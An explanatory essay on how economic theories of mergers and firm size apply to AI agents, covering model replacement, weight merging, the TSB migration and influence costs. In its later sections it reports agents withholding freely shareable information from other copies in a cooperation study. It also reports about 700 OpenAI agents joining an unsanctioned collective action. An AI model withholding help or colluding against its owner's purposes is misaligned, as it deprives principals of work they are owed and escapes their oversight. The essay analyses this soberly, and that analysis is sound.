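An acquirer might use AI to record what the target's staff know before they leave. But a café manager who expects headquarters to copy everything she learns has less reason to learn it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation may discourage people from investing in their skills. An AI agent that reliably pursued the company's goal would not need a personal incentive to learn. In the model, a manager's fallback matters because her interests differ from those of headquarters, so this argument for local ownership depends on a conflict of interest. The arguments based on slow connections and limited capacity would apply even to agents with identical goals.

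### Knowledge that copies with the weights

Some human skills are very hard to record. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) retell how engineers at Matsushita tried to build a home bread-making machine in 1985. The dough kept baking unevenly, and comparing X-rays of machine-kneaded and hand-kneaded loaves didn't show the engineers how to automate the baker's skill.

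A trained AI model also has abilities that nobody can put into words. It may be good at spotting fraud, for example, even though neither its developers nor the model can state the patterns it uses. Chatterji and colleagues call this machine-tacit knowledge. It is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies the ability without needing to explain or interpret it. Patel's argument that a firm could copy its best teams relies on this.

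Copying a model's weights preserves the whole model, but to transfer one skill to another model, a company has to train the second model on the first one's answers or merge their weights. Either method may lose some of the skill. Many companies also rent their models and never hold the weights. If the vendor withdraws a model, the customer loses access to its tacit knowledge, much as an acquirer loses an expert's when the expert resigns.

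If two merging companies rent the same model and neither trains it further, their agents have identical weights, so anything the agents have learned on the job is somewhere else. Some of it is in the working context, the text the model is processing at the time, and is lost when the task ends unless the system saves it. The rest may be in memory files, in tools, and in the heads of the people who work with the agents.

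### What a company can lose when it replaces a model

Memory files are easy to copy, but their effect depends on the model that reads them. Suppose a customer-service agent has a note to refund late deliveries "when the customer has a good case". The old model approves 60% of claims, and the company is happy with that. A new model, given the same note, approves 90%. The company has lost part of its refund policy even though it kept the file, because the old model's weights determined what counted as a good case.

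Tools can cause similar trouble. If the old model often wrote the day and month in the wrong order, an engineer may have added a script that swaps them. If the new model gets dates right, the script creates errors. The remaining staff may not know why the script is there, especially if the engineer left after the merger.

Working relationships with people are harder to transfer. Employees learn how to phrase requests to an agent and which of its answers to check. Those habits may not suit its replacement, so employees may trust the new agent where it is weak or waste time checking work it does well. An agent may also have relied on one person in the warehouse for news of delays. A contact list can preserve that person's name but not the knowledge of when to call, and the person may respond differently to an unfamiliar agent.

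Slow relearning is a problem specific to people, but incomplete notes and unexplained scripts make coordination harder for AI agents too. How much a company loses also depends on how it consolidates its models. Under common control, the existing models stay in place, so each can keep its own notes and tools. Replacing them with copies of another model is riskier, because the new model must work with notes and tools that a different model produced.

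A company can limit the damage by running both models on the same past cases before it switches, then reviewing the cases they handle differently. In the refund example, this would reveal the jump from 60% to 90% before any customer received the extra money. If the company can still run the old model after the switch, it can use that model on new cases the replacement has trouble with. The answers would show how the old model would have handled those cases, even if nobody could explain why.

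## Joining two sets of systems and routines

Running an old system beside its replacement makes a merger safer, but it postpones the savings. Two payroll systems need two sets of licences, engineers and security checks, and the merged company pays for both until it switches one off. Before it can do that, it has to find out what the business uses each system for, including uses nobody wrote down.

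### The five steps of integration

The acquirer first decides how much to integrate. With too little integration, the synergies never appear, and two sales teams go on visiting the same customers. But too much disrupts work that was going well, and the target starts to miss its product launches.

The acquirer then chooses which system to keep. Its own is the obvious choice because its staff already know it, but if that system lacks something the target's staff need, they will start keeping private spreadsheets to make up for it. A new system that combines the best of both avoids this problem, but nobody has used one in a real business yet.

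Next, engineers map the data and procedures of one system onto the other. The same label can mean different things in the two companies. Suppose one retailer calls anyone who bought something in the past year an active customer, while the other allows two years. The merged list could contain every name and still give the wrong number of active customers. A check that all the records arrived won't catch this, and the company may notice only when a discount goes to the wrong people.

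The switch-over moves real work to the surviving system, either all at once or in stages. If everything moves at once, every fault appears on the same day. Moving in stages limits the damage but requires temporary links between the two systems, and those links can also fail.

Finally, the company retires the old system. Problems at this step come from uses nobody listed, such as a yearly tax report that a forgotten program produced.

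### Coordination and autonomy

Companies that buy small technology firms often find that integration destroys the inventiveness they paid for. In *Integrating Acquired Capabilities*, Puranam and Singh (2009) ask why acquirers still use structural integration, which puts the related activities of both companies into one organisational unit.

Structural integration harms the target in two ways. In a larger unit, each person's reward depends on more people's work, so talented employees may lose motivation or leave. The unit also needs common procedures and a common chain of command, which replace routines that may have worked well. Puranam and Singh point out that change can be disruptive even when the new arrangement is better.

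The benefit is better coordination, because people who share procedures, goals and a manager can predict what the others will do. This matters most when the two companies' work is interdependent, so that the value of one activity depends on how another is done. If the target makes a chip for the acquirer's router, a change to either product may require a change to the other. If the target sells a finished product, the two engineering teams can mostly ignore each other. So the gain from coordination grows with interdependence, but the harm to the target doesn't directly depend on it.

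People can also coordinate without structural integration. If they have enough common ground, meaning knowledge they share and know they share, they can adjust to one another without a common manager.

Puranam and Singh tested these ideas on 207 technology acquisitions by 49 computer hardware companies. Acquirers were more likely to integrate a target structurally if they had bought it for a component rather than a standalone product, but common ground weakened that tendency. But the study shows only what acquirers chose, which is good evidence of what works only if acquirers usually choose well.

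Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006) found in *Organizing for innovation* that structural integration made targets that had not launched a product before the acquisition less likely to launch one. Immediately after the acquisition, it made launches less likely for all targets, but these effects disappeared as the targets' development work matured. This suggests waiting to integrate an inexperienced target. However, acquirers chose which targets to integrate, so the integrated ones may have differed in other ways. An acquirer that needs the target's component for its next product may also be unable to wait.

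Much of the loss of motivation would disappear for AI agents, because it depends on human feelings and individuals' interest in their own rewards. A new procedure could still break a routine that worked, even if every agent had the same goal. Copies of one model may need less structural integration than two groups of people, because they start with much common ground.

### TSB's move from the Lloyds platform

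The British bank TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer platform. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of its own platform, Proteo. According to The Register (2019), TSB paid Lloyds £200 million a year for hosting and hoped to save about £160 million a year by moving. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), in which the regulator fined TSB for its handling of the move, states that the contract allowed the bank to stay on Lloyds's platform until July 2024.

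Sabadell's computing subsidiary, Sabis, built the British version with 85 outside suppliers. TSB set a target date of November 2017 and planned backwards from it. When the work fell behind, TSB publicly promised to move in early 2018. Its board approved a new plan almost a month after that promise. To meet the new date, TSB ran tests in parallel that it had intended to run one after another. The last tests finished the day before the board met to approve the move.

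The new platform had two data centres that were supposed to work together, so that either could take over if the other failed. Shortly before the move, TSB accepted a proposal from Sabis to run the load tests on only one of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees banks' financial soundness, reported in its *Final Notice* (2022) that TSB's IT staff made this decision informally and kept no record of it. They considered it purely technical, so they didn't refer it to senior management. TSB (2019) said in a public statement that the specification called for identical data centres but that some of their settings were inconsistent.

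TSB also lacked the documents it needed to check the work. It had agreed to accept records of the settings instead of design documents, which meant it couldn't check whether Sabis had followed the design. Two months before the move, TSB decided not to require a full set of those records either. Sabis wrote to confirm that it was ready, but the Financial Conduct Authority found that its letter and its suppliers' confirmations partly described intentions rather than finished work. TSB's former chief information officer later paid a fine because, according to the Bank of England, he hadn't sufficiently considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board that Sabis was ready.

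TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018, with almost no possibility of returning to the Lloyds platform. The data arrived safely. Which?'s *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (2018) puts the transfer at 1.3 billion records for five million customers, and TSB says every account was correct to the penny.

The services that used the data failed almost immediately. About 40 customers reported seeing other people's finances, and TSB took online banking down an hour after it went live. The next day, only about 10% of internet banking logins succeeded, and 59% of the payments attempted there failed. Customers phoned instead, but faulty settings left only a quarter of the planned line capacity available. Those who reached the automated menu faced waits of about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Others went to branches, where printers and card readers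 were failing too.

Up to 1.9 million TSB customers couldn't bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. TSB didn't return to normal until 10 December, and it had received 225,492 complaints by the following April. About 80,000 customers moved their accounts elsewhere in 2018, 30,000 more than the year before, according to BBC News' *TSB suffers £105m loss after computer chaos*.

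Most of the cost figures come from TSB's 2018 results, published in 2019, and its annual report. The figures for the fines come from the Bank of England.

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Preparation during 2018 | 417.3 |
| Migration-related income from Lloyds | −318.3 |
| Compensation, fraud, extra staff and lost income after the move | 330.2 |
| Regulators' fines on the bank | 48.7 |
| Net cost | 477.9 |

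The net cost equals about three years of the savings TSB had hoped for. Without the failure, the net cost of preparation in 2018 would have equalled about seven months of savings, though the table excludes what TSB spent in earlier years. TSB also expected to recover £153 million from Sabis, but Sabadell owned both companies, so that payment alone wouldn't reduce the group's loss.

TSB commissioned an independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May. The review's main criticisms were that TSB moved its customers in a single event, to a platform that wasn't ready, run by a supplier that couldn't operate it (ITPro, *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration*). TSB's board disagreed with parts of the review, pointing to nine successful rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But according to Computer Weekly, the review concluded that TSB hadn't tested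 the platform on a large enough scale to find the problems. The bank had 5.2 million customers, who made about 900,000 login attempts on the Monday after the move.

The Financial Conduct Authority thinks testing both data centres together would probably have revealed the inconsistent settings. It would not have fixed the phone lines or the branch printers, so the lack of this test doesn't explain the whole failure. Moving in stages might not have been enough either, because an early stage is a good test only if it resembles the later ones. TSB had already moved its cash machines, card payments and mortgages, but these services were simpler and involved fewer suppliers than those that failed.

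### Acquirers that impose one system

Sabadell had a history of buying Spanish banks and moving them onto its own system, Proteo, which the Prudential Regulation Authority describes as proven in Spain. An acquirer that does this already knows its system's faults, and only the target's data and procedures have to change. Each purchase also gives the acquirer more practice.

TSB differed from those earlier purchases because its version of Proteo needed extensive changes for British banking and ran in new data centres, with many suppliers that Sabis had never managed. Sabadell had tested the Spanish system, but its experience with that system was a much weaker guide to how the British one would perform.

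The broader evidence for imposing one system is indirect. The census studies found higher productivity in acquired factories, and the acquirers may have achieved this by introducing better methods, but new machines or the replacement of weak managers could also explain it. Practice with one system does not seem to be enough, because serial acquirers' later deals do worse on average than their earlier ones. A tested system seems most useful when the new target closely resembles the earlier ones.

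### Connecting or replacing AI agents

A company that puts different models under common control can keep them all running, so it doesn't have to move one model's abilities into another. It still has to reconcile the interfaces between them. A warehouse agent may record the day a parcel leaves as its "delivery date", while a customer service agent reads that date as the day the parcel arrives. A controller that gives instructions in ordinary language, like Sakana AI's Conductor, can connect the two agents without detecting the difference. Private codes between agents cause similar errors.

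This cost can return after integration is complete. If a vendor updates one of the models, the model's answers may change in length or format, and a controller that relied on the old format may misread them. Like TSB, the company depends on a system whose operator depends on outside suppliers. It needs to retest the connected system after each important update, because a vendor's tests of its own model won't cover the connections.

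Replacement by copies avoids most of this mapping, because one model now does all the work. The difficulty is reproducing what the old agents did, including useful things that nobody asked for. A company can replay old cases through the new model, but it needs a lot of them to find rare differences. If a difference appears independently in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n test cases all miss it is

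(1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,600 test cases, the company has a 20% chance of missing a difference that affects one case in 1,000, and an 85% chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000. It would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer difference. Replaying that many cases would be impractical for human staff but may be easy for AI agents with complete logs, although someone still has to recognise the difference as a mistake.

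Replaying cases one at a time also can't show what happens when thousands of copies use the same database at once. TSB's pilot had this weakness. An AI consolidation can be easier to reverse than TSB's move if the company keeps the old weights or its vendor keeps offering the old model. The company could give the new model a tenth of the work and return that work to the old one if errors rose, though it could not take back payments or messages the new model had already sent.

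### How skills interfere when weights merge

Combining models puts several sets of skills into one set of weights, where they can interfere. The simplest method is to average the models weight by weight. If a weight starts at w and training changes it by d₁ in the first specialist, d₂ in the second and so on, then for n specialists

merged weight = w + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Training on code raises it to 0.70 in one specialist model, and training on customer letters lowers it to 0.40 in another. Averaging the two gives the merged model a weight of 0.55, which keeps only a quarter of the change that helped with code and moves in the wrong direction for letters. Averaging also weakens changes that don't conflict. If only one of six specialists changed a weight, the merged model keeps a sixth of that change.

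Early methods tried to fix this with arithmetic alone. Task arithmetic, from 2022, adds the changes instead of averaging them, so changes that only one specialist made can be kept in full. In the example, it gives 0.60, which suits neither skill. TIES-Merging, from 2023, discards each specialist's smallest changes. Then, for each weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, it would give 0.70, which keeps the change for code and drops the one for letters.

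Skills can interfere even when the specialists changed different weights. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in turn, each equal to 1, and both skills require doubling it. One specialist doubles the first weight and the other doubles the second. A model with both changes quadruples the signal.

Models trained from different starting points are even harder to average. A network's internal units can appear in any order without affecting its answers. If the first unit detects dates and the second detects prices in one model, but the order is reversed in another, averaging the weights gives two units that each respond to a mixture of dates and prices. Specialists that started from the same saved model usually don't have this problem because their units are still in the same order.

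Liang and colleagues' six specialists at Kuaishou had this advantage, yet the best merge without further training kept less than half of their gain. Training the averaged model to imitate the specialists recovered nearly all of the gain, which was possible because the specialists were still available as teachers.

Benchmarks cover only the skills someone chose to test, so a nearly full recovery doesn't rule out the loss of a rare but useful habit. The experiment also kept the specialists apart until each had finished its own training, which is like letting an acquired company finish its first product before absorbing it. A company that wanted its specialists to keep improving separately would have to repeat the merge after each improvement or let the merged model fall behind.

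### Which costs would remain

Mapping records, building links, moving the data and training a merged model are mostly one-off costs, although a company pays them again each time it consolidates. Continuing costs include retesting interfaces after vendor updates and maintaining any translation layer between two systems the company keeps.

Faster labour would reduce the time needed to write code, compare records and run tests. TSB ran out of time, and quicker engineers might have finished its tests in the planned order. An AI agent with access to both data centres could also have compared their settings quickly. But managers might respond to faster work by setting an earlier deadline, and the tests would run late again. Extra agents to answer the phones would have helped TSB less than one might expect, because many calls never got through and the staff's screens depended on the failing platform.

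Undocumented dependencies are harder, because an agent can't test for a use it doesn't know about. An agent could find some of them in the logs, such as a program that opens a file every night. Others appear only under heavy load or at the end of the tax year. An agent can simulate a heavy load, but it may have to wait for the tax year to end. A company can prepare for these by keeping the old system's data and programs in working order for a full year after the switch-over, even if no customer uses them.

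## Conflicting interests inside the merged organisation

Once two companies share a budget, their managers compete for it. Suppose a chip maker sells chips to a router company. Before a merger, they negotiate the price, and either can look for another partner. Afterwards, one headquarters sets the price and decides how much each side may spend, so managers on both sides try to influence headquarters.

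A merger ends the haggling between the two companies, which can be wasteful. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), illustrate the waste with a game in which two people each demand a share of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both people get what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Even rational players can end up with nothing, because if each demands the whole dollar, neither can gain by asking for less. This waste almost disappears when a buyer faces two competing suppliers. So a merger prevents the least waste when both companies have other partners to choose from, but their managers will still compete for headquarters' favour.

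### Influence costs

Milgrom and Roberts call the losses from this competition influence costs. They arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, and when the organisation tries to stop them. Staff spend time lobbying, and headquarters makes worse decisions when they distort or withhold information. Headquarters can restrict communication with the people a decision affects, but then it loses access to what those people know.

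Headquarters can't ignore lobbying, because it often needs the lobbyists' information. Suppose an older division wants a newly acquired one to buy its parts. The older division charges 10 for a part to cover its overheads, and an outside supplier charges 8. If making one more part costs the older division only 6, the company saves 2 by buying internally. If it costs 9, the company loses 1. The older division has reason to claim the cost is 6 in both cases, and it knows the true figure better than anyone else.

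Promises don't solve the problem either. A company may promise to promote its most productive worker, but when the job becomes vacant it will want the best-qualified candidate. Workers who expect this take time away from their present work to improve their credentials.

These problems also affect acquirers that plan to leave the target alone and intervene only when it helps. Dai suggested a similar arrangement for AI firms. Milgrom and Roberts argue that such arrangements fail among people because the power to intervene can also be used harmfully, and some people will gain from harmful interventions.

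Milgrom and Roberts give the example of Tenneco, then America's largest conglomerate (a company with several unrelated businesses). Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 and decided to run it independently. Within a year it had lost 34% of Houston's managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and could no longer keep Houston as a distinct unit. Houston had paid key people large bonuses linked to production, but a Tenneco executive insisted on "the same standard of compensation" for everyone. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that Tenneco's executives saw a chance to cut pay, or that employees in other divisions wanted the same bonuses.

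That explanation is plausible, but Krug and Shill found that acquired companies in general lose a similar share of their executives in the first year, so many of Houston's managers might have left whatever Tenneco did about pay.

Companies can reduce lobbying by giving employees less to gain from it. In 1990, Milgrom and Roberts described Japanese firms that offered key decision makers lifetime employment, kept pay differences small within each age group and promoted people largely by seniority. These firms could consult their employees widely without encouraging much lobbying, but they sometimes had to pass over the best candidate for a job. Some universities make each school fund itself from its own revenue, which gives schools less to gain from complaining to the central administration but makes it harder to move money where it would do the most good.

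The prospect of layoffs makes lobbying worse, according to *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992). The paper argues that a declining unit creates additional influence costs in a company with several units, and that these costs would be smaller or absent in a company with a single focus. This may explain why companies sell weak units, often to buyers in related businesses. Mergers often lead to layoffs too, so headquarters may face the most lobbying just when it needs honest reports about which jobs and systems to keep.

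### How weak divisions attract investment

In Meyer and colleagues' model, lobbying wastes managers' time but doesn't change where the company invests. Scharfstein and Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, explain how managers' efforts to gain more for themselves could also misdirect investment. Their model has two divisions, each with its own manager, and a chief executive who works for outside investors. A manager can spend time running his division or improving his job prospects elsewhere, for example by speaking at industry conferences. To keep him, the chief executive must ensure that

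w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

Here w is his extra cash pay, and g(r) is the value of his outside offer after he spends time r improving it. The division's output is θk(I), where θ is its productivity and I is its new investment. Managers enjoy running a productive division, and they value this enjoyment at a small fraction γ of its output.

The manager of a strong division already enjoys his job enough to stay, so a better outside offer gains him little. He also loses more by taking time away from work, because his division would have produced more in that time. The manager of a weak division has less to lose, so he is more likely to look for offers and demand something extra to stay.

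The chief executive can satisfy him with cash or with a larger share of the investment budget. Suppose γ is 5%, and the chief executive also gets a personal benefit worth 5% of the whole company's output. The manager of the weak division wants an extra $1 million. Paying him in cash would use $1 million that the chief executive could otherwise spend on perks for herself. She could instead move investment to his division, raising its output by $20 million and lowering the strong division's by $25 million. He would get a benefit worth $1 million, and she would lose 5% of the $5 million fall in total output, or $250,000. She would therefore move the investment, which would cost investors $5 million in output.

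A chief executive might make the same choice even if she couldn't spend the money on herself. If she planned to sell shares soon, she might hold down cash pay to make current earnings look better.

The model predicts that investment is misallocated most when one division is much stronger than the other and the chief executive has little stake in the company's value. If both divisions are weak, both managers demand more and the chief executive pays both in cash, because taking investment from one would mean paying that manager even more. If the company were split up, the manager of a weak division could still look for offers, but his new chief executive couldn't take investment from another division to satisfy him.

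Both conflicts of interest matter in this model. Investors would prefer to pay managers in cash, so a chief executive who shared investors' interests would mostly pay them that way. If managers made no demands, even a chief executive who wanted a large empire would have reason to invest where returns were highest, because she would also want the empire to be valuable.

### Evidence from diversified companies

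Several studies fit the model. Scharfstein and Stein cite research by Rajan and colleagues, who found that companies in several industries invested relatively more than stand-alone companies in industries with weak prospects, and relatively less in those with strong prospects. The difference was greatest in companies whose industries had the most unequal prospects.

In a related paper, *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (1998), Scharfstein studied conglomerates and measured investment opportunities by Tobin's q, which compares companies' market value with the cost of their assets. Divisions' investment barely responded to their industry's q, but responded more when top managers owned a larger share of the company. By 1994, only 32% of the conglomerates were still independent and diversified. Another 33% had sold their unrelated divisions to focus on one business, and their investment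 had become more like that of stand-alone companies.

These comparisons assume that a conglomerate's division would otherwise have invested like a stand-alone company in the same industry. Maksimovic and Phillips (2013), in *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm*, argue that the two may differ because companies choose whether to diversify. In their model, a firm's margin in an industry, v, is its productivity there multiplied by the price of its output. Costs rise with output in each industry at a rate a, and with the firm's total output at a rate b. A firm does best by operating in both industries when

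uv₁ < v₂ < v₁/u, where u = b/(a + b)

If a and b are equal, u is one half, so a firm diversifies when its margin in one industry is between half and twice its margin in the other. A firm that is exceptionally good in one industry and poor in the other specialises. A diversified firm could look badly run compared with such specialists, even though diversifying was its best choice.

The same problem affects the "conglomerate discount", the finding that investors value diversified companies less than comparable sets of stand-alone ones. Maksimovic and Phillips report that the discount always shrinks, and sometimes becomes a premium, when researchers account for the decision to diversify. In one study, most of the discount arose because acquirers had bought businesses that investors already valued below the industry average. In another, Belén Villalonga used census data to identify single-industry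 companies more accurately, and found that diversified companies were worth more than comparable stand-alone ones.

Chevalier (2004), in *What Do We Know About Cross-subsidization?*, examined how companies invested before they merged with others in different industries. The merging companies couldn't yet subsidise each other, so any pattern that looked like a subsidy must have had another cause. The strongest reply to this objection comes from Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein, who followed the same divisions before and after they left conglomerates. A division's investment responded more to its opportunities after it became independent. However, companies choose which divisions to spin off, and these may have been the ones that headquarters managed worst.

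The evidence that some companies misallocate capital, especially those whose executives have weak incentives, is therefore better than the evidence that diversified companies waste money on average. Most of the evidence also comes from outside the companies. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, which surveyed chief financial officers, notes that there is little direct evidence of how much people inside firms notice such problems.

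### What it takes to share a goal

Dai expected costs like these to disappear in a company whose AI workers all tried to do what its chief executive wanted. The manager of a weak division would report its poor prospects honestly and might recommend closing it. Headquarters could consult everyone without inviting lobbying, and wouldn't need to offer managers larger budgets to keep them from leaving.

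Consolidated agents avoid conflicting interests only if they act on the same goal in every task and context where their decisions affect one another. Agents that pursue the company's profit in tests but favour their own department in daily work don't meet this condition. Nor do agents whose goals refer to themselves. For example, two copies of one model might each have the goal of finishing "my task" first. They would describe this goal in the same words, but "my task" refers to a different task for each copy, so they would compete for the same computing time.

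If all the copies pursue the company's total profit, they have no conflict of interest, though they may still disagree about the facts. But copies can work for different principals, the people or organisations they act for. If the sales and support departments each tell a copy to defend the department's budget, the copies will lobby headquarters much as human managers would. More obedient copies might lobby harder, so the company would need to change the copies' instructions.

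Different models under common control may interpret the same instruction differently because of their training. But they don't necessarily conflict more than copies of a single model do. Copies that each manage a department have more to lobby for than different models that the controller asks one narrow question each.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects copies of an AI to have no conflicts with one another. But he thinks the conflict between an AI chief executive and the shareholders would get worse, because the AI would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, removing the conflicts between copies would leave only the conflict between the chief executive and investors. The AI might still build a company that was too large, but it wouldn't need to misdirect investment to satisfy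 division managers.

A company also needs evidence that its agents share a goal. Without that evidence, the company will keep auditing their reports and restricting what they can tell one another, even if the agents are perfectly loyal.

### Copies that withhold free help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether copies of one model would help each other when they lost nothing by helping. Each group of ten copies played for 20 rounds. Every copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A public directory listed who had what. Copies could request and send as much information as they liked, and they kept whatever they sent. Their instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue, but each copy earned revenue only for tasks it completed itself.

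A simple program that always asked for what it needed, answered every request and submitted finished tasks immediately completed 204 tasks per game. The eight models, all from 2025, ranged from 161 tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 12 for GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI's o3 completed only 34, compared with 103 for the weaker o3-mini. But across all eight models, the results barely correlated with a common measure of general ability, so they don't support the idea that more capable models are less cooperative.

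A low score could mean that agents withheld information or that they played badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. They tested cooperation by having the system make all the requests, which left the agents to decide whether to answer. They tested competence by having the system answer every request, so the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their work. The table shows the results as a percentage of the program's score.

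| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

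o3 is the clearest case of withholding. It did very well when the system answered requests on its behalf and badly when it had to answer them itself. A keyword search found language about withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first in 39.3% of o3's private notes, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

Some of this may have been confusion about the rules. In another note, o3 wrote that it would wait for replies before sending anything, to "retain what I need", although senders kept the information they sent. Withholding alone is also a poor explanation for o3-mini's results, since its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when the system made the requests automatically. In the normal game it had answered about 95% of requests, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. The automatic requests may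 have disrupted its play in some other way.

Small changes to the game helped. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's score from 34 tasks to 100. Explaining the best strategy in three short steps raised it from 34 to 63 and doubled GPT-5-mini's score. Hiding the other agents' revenue helped GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, so a company that ranks its agents by individual results may encourage them to compete.

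Yadav and colleagues also doubled the groups to 20 agents and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is the percentage of completable tasks (those the agents had enough information to complete) that were submitted, while the second matches completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that 20 agents could complete. When both group sizes are measured the second way, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.5% to 73.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 66.0% to 50.9% and DeepSeek-R1 from 42.2% to 20.4%, while o3 rose slightly from 17.2% to 18.4%. The falls may come from overload as well as withholding, because agents in larger groups have more messages to handle.

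Agents can also cooperate for a purpose their owner never approved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in an unsanctioned joint action. This shows that many agents can work towards the same end for a while, not that they shared a lasting goal. Some may have joined because others had, and those that stayed out may have had different aims or other work to do. Dai's argument also requires agents to share the company's goal, and agents that cooperate closely against the company could do more harm than agents that compete with one another.

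Influence costs and misallocated investment come from conflicts of interest and don't depend on pride or resentment, so they can also arise among AI agents with different goals. They aren't inevitable, since copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro shared information freely without any bonus. Before relaxing checks on its own agents, a company could run a similar test with real work, automating one side of an exchange to see whether the agents on the other side help. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the agents' instructions or gave them a different kind of task.

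## Why coordination costs rise with size in companies

Even if nobody in a company lobbied or withheld information, people would still have to keep track of one another's work and understand the company's plan, which Rohin Shah found hard. Economists have several models of why coordination costs grow with a company's size, and AI would change a different quantity in each model.

### Counting the channels

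A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A company of 50 has 1,225, so two such companies have 2,450 in total. Merging them adds 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs with one person from each company. This more than doubles the number of possible pairs, even though the total number of employees stays the same.

A central office with one coordinator needs only one link to each person, or 100 links for 100 people, but it can become a bottleneck. If each person sends it one question a day and each answer takes ten minutes, 50 people create about eight hours of work a day and 100 create almost 17. A second coordinator would double the capacity, but the two would then have to keep their answers consistent.

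Most colleagues never need to talk, so the number of possible pairs exaggerates the cost. To see when it matters, imagine that two groups of m people merge. The merger makes each person's daily work worth s more, and each pair that spans the two groups costs c a day in messages and reading time. If every such pair has to stay in touch, the merger pays when 2ms > cm², or

m < 2s / c

With s at $10 and c at 40 cents, two groups of 50 break even. If AI cuts the cost per pair by 90%, the limit rises to two groups of 500.

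The limit disappears if the number of contacts each person needs stops growing. If everyone needs only five contacts in the other group, the total cost is 5cm, and the merger pays at any size as long as s is more than 2.5c, or $1 in the example. Dividing the work well can therefore matter more than making messages cheaper. People also tend to send more messages when they are cheap, which gives others more to read.

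### What gets lost between layers

Larger companies usually need more layers of management, because one manager can supervise only a limited number of people. If each manager passes on 90% of what the level above intended, 73% remains after three handovers and 59% after five. Williamson (1967) argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* that this loss limits how large a firm can profitably grow.

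Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed a story or picture from one to the next. In one, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson thought the loss would occur even if everyone's objectives matched, according to long extracts from his article quoted in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015). Messages change as people retell them, and an executive who was already fully occupied has to give up some detail about the old business to learn about the new one.

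A merger can add a layer of management. If a new chief executive takes charge of two companies that each had three handovers, the fourth handover reduces the share that survives from 73% to 66%. If output per worker depends on that share, it falls by a tenth, so the synergies have to be worth more than the lost output. The new chief executive could avoid the extra layer by supervising both companies' senior managers directly, but each of them would then get less of her time.

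Williamson's model can be written as

profit = sᵏ × (v × aᵏ − w)

where k is the number of handovers, s is how many people each manager supervises, and a is the share that survives a handover. A production worker's output is worth v if instructions arrive intact, and w is the cost of that worker, including a share of the managers' pay. The table shows the most profitable size when each manager supervises ten people, v is 100 and w is 50.

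| Share that survives each handover | Best number of handovers | Production workers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 2 | 100 |
| 90% | 6 | 1 million |
| 95% | 13 | 10 trillion |

If anything is lost at each handover, the firm's best size is finite, but when 95% is kept, that size is more than a thousand times the world's population. The model assumes that the firm can sell any amount at the same price, so a real firm would run out of customers long before reaching that size. If AI agents lost much less at each handover than people do, this particular limit could remain in theory without affecting any real company.

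AI agents can pass a document through any number of layers without changing a word, and the controller can send the original to everyone. Information would still be lost if agents interpreted the same words differently, or if the controller couldn't read everything and had to rely on summaries from below.

Errors also don't have to accumulate as Williamson assumed. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that a firm with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original. But a manager who asks a subordinate to repeat an instruction can correct a mistake before it goes further, so more of the instruction is passed on correctly.

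They argue instead that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. In their simulation, a boss and an honest, obedient worker exchange slightly garbled messages. A boss with poor information asks worse questions, gets worse answers and then knows even less. Control collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each. It never collapsed in an earlier version, in which answer quality fell in proportion to question quality. The collapse appeared only after they made answers worsen faster than questions, citing Bartlett's experiments, so the simulation is weak evidence that collapse is inevitable.

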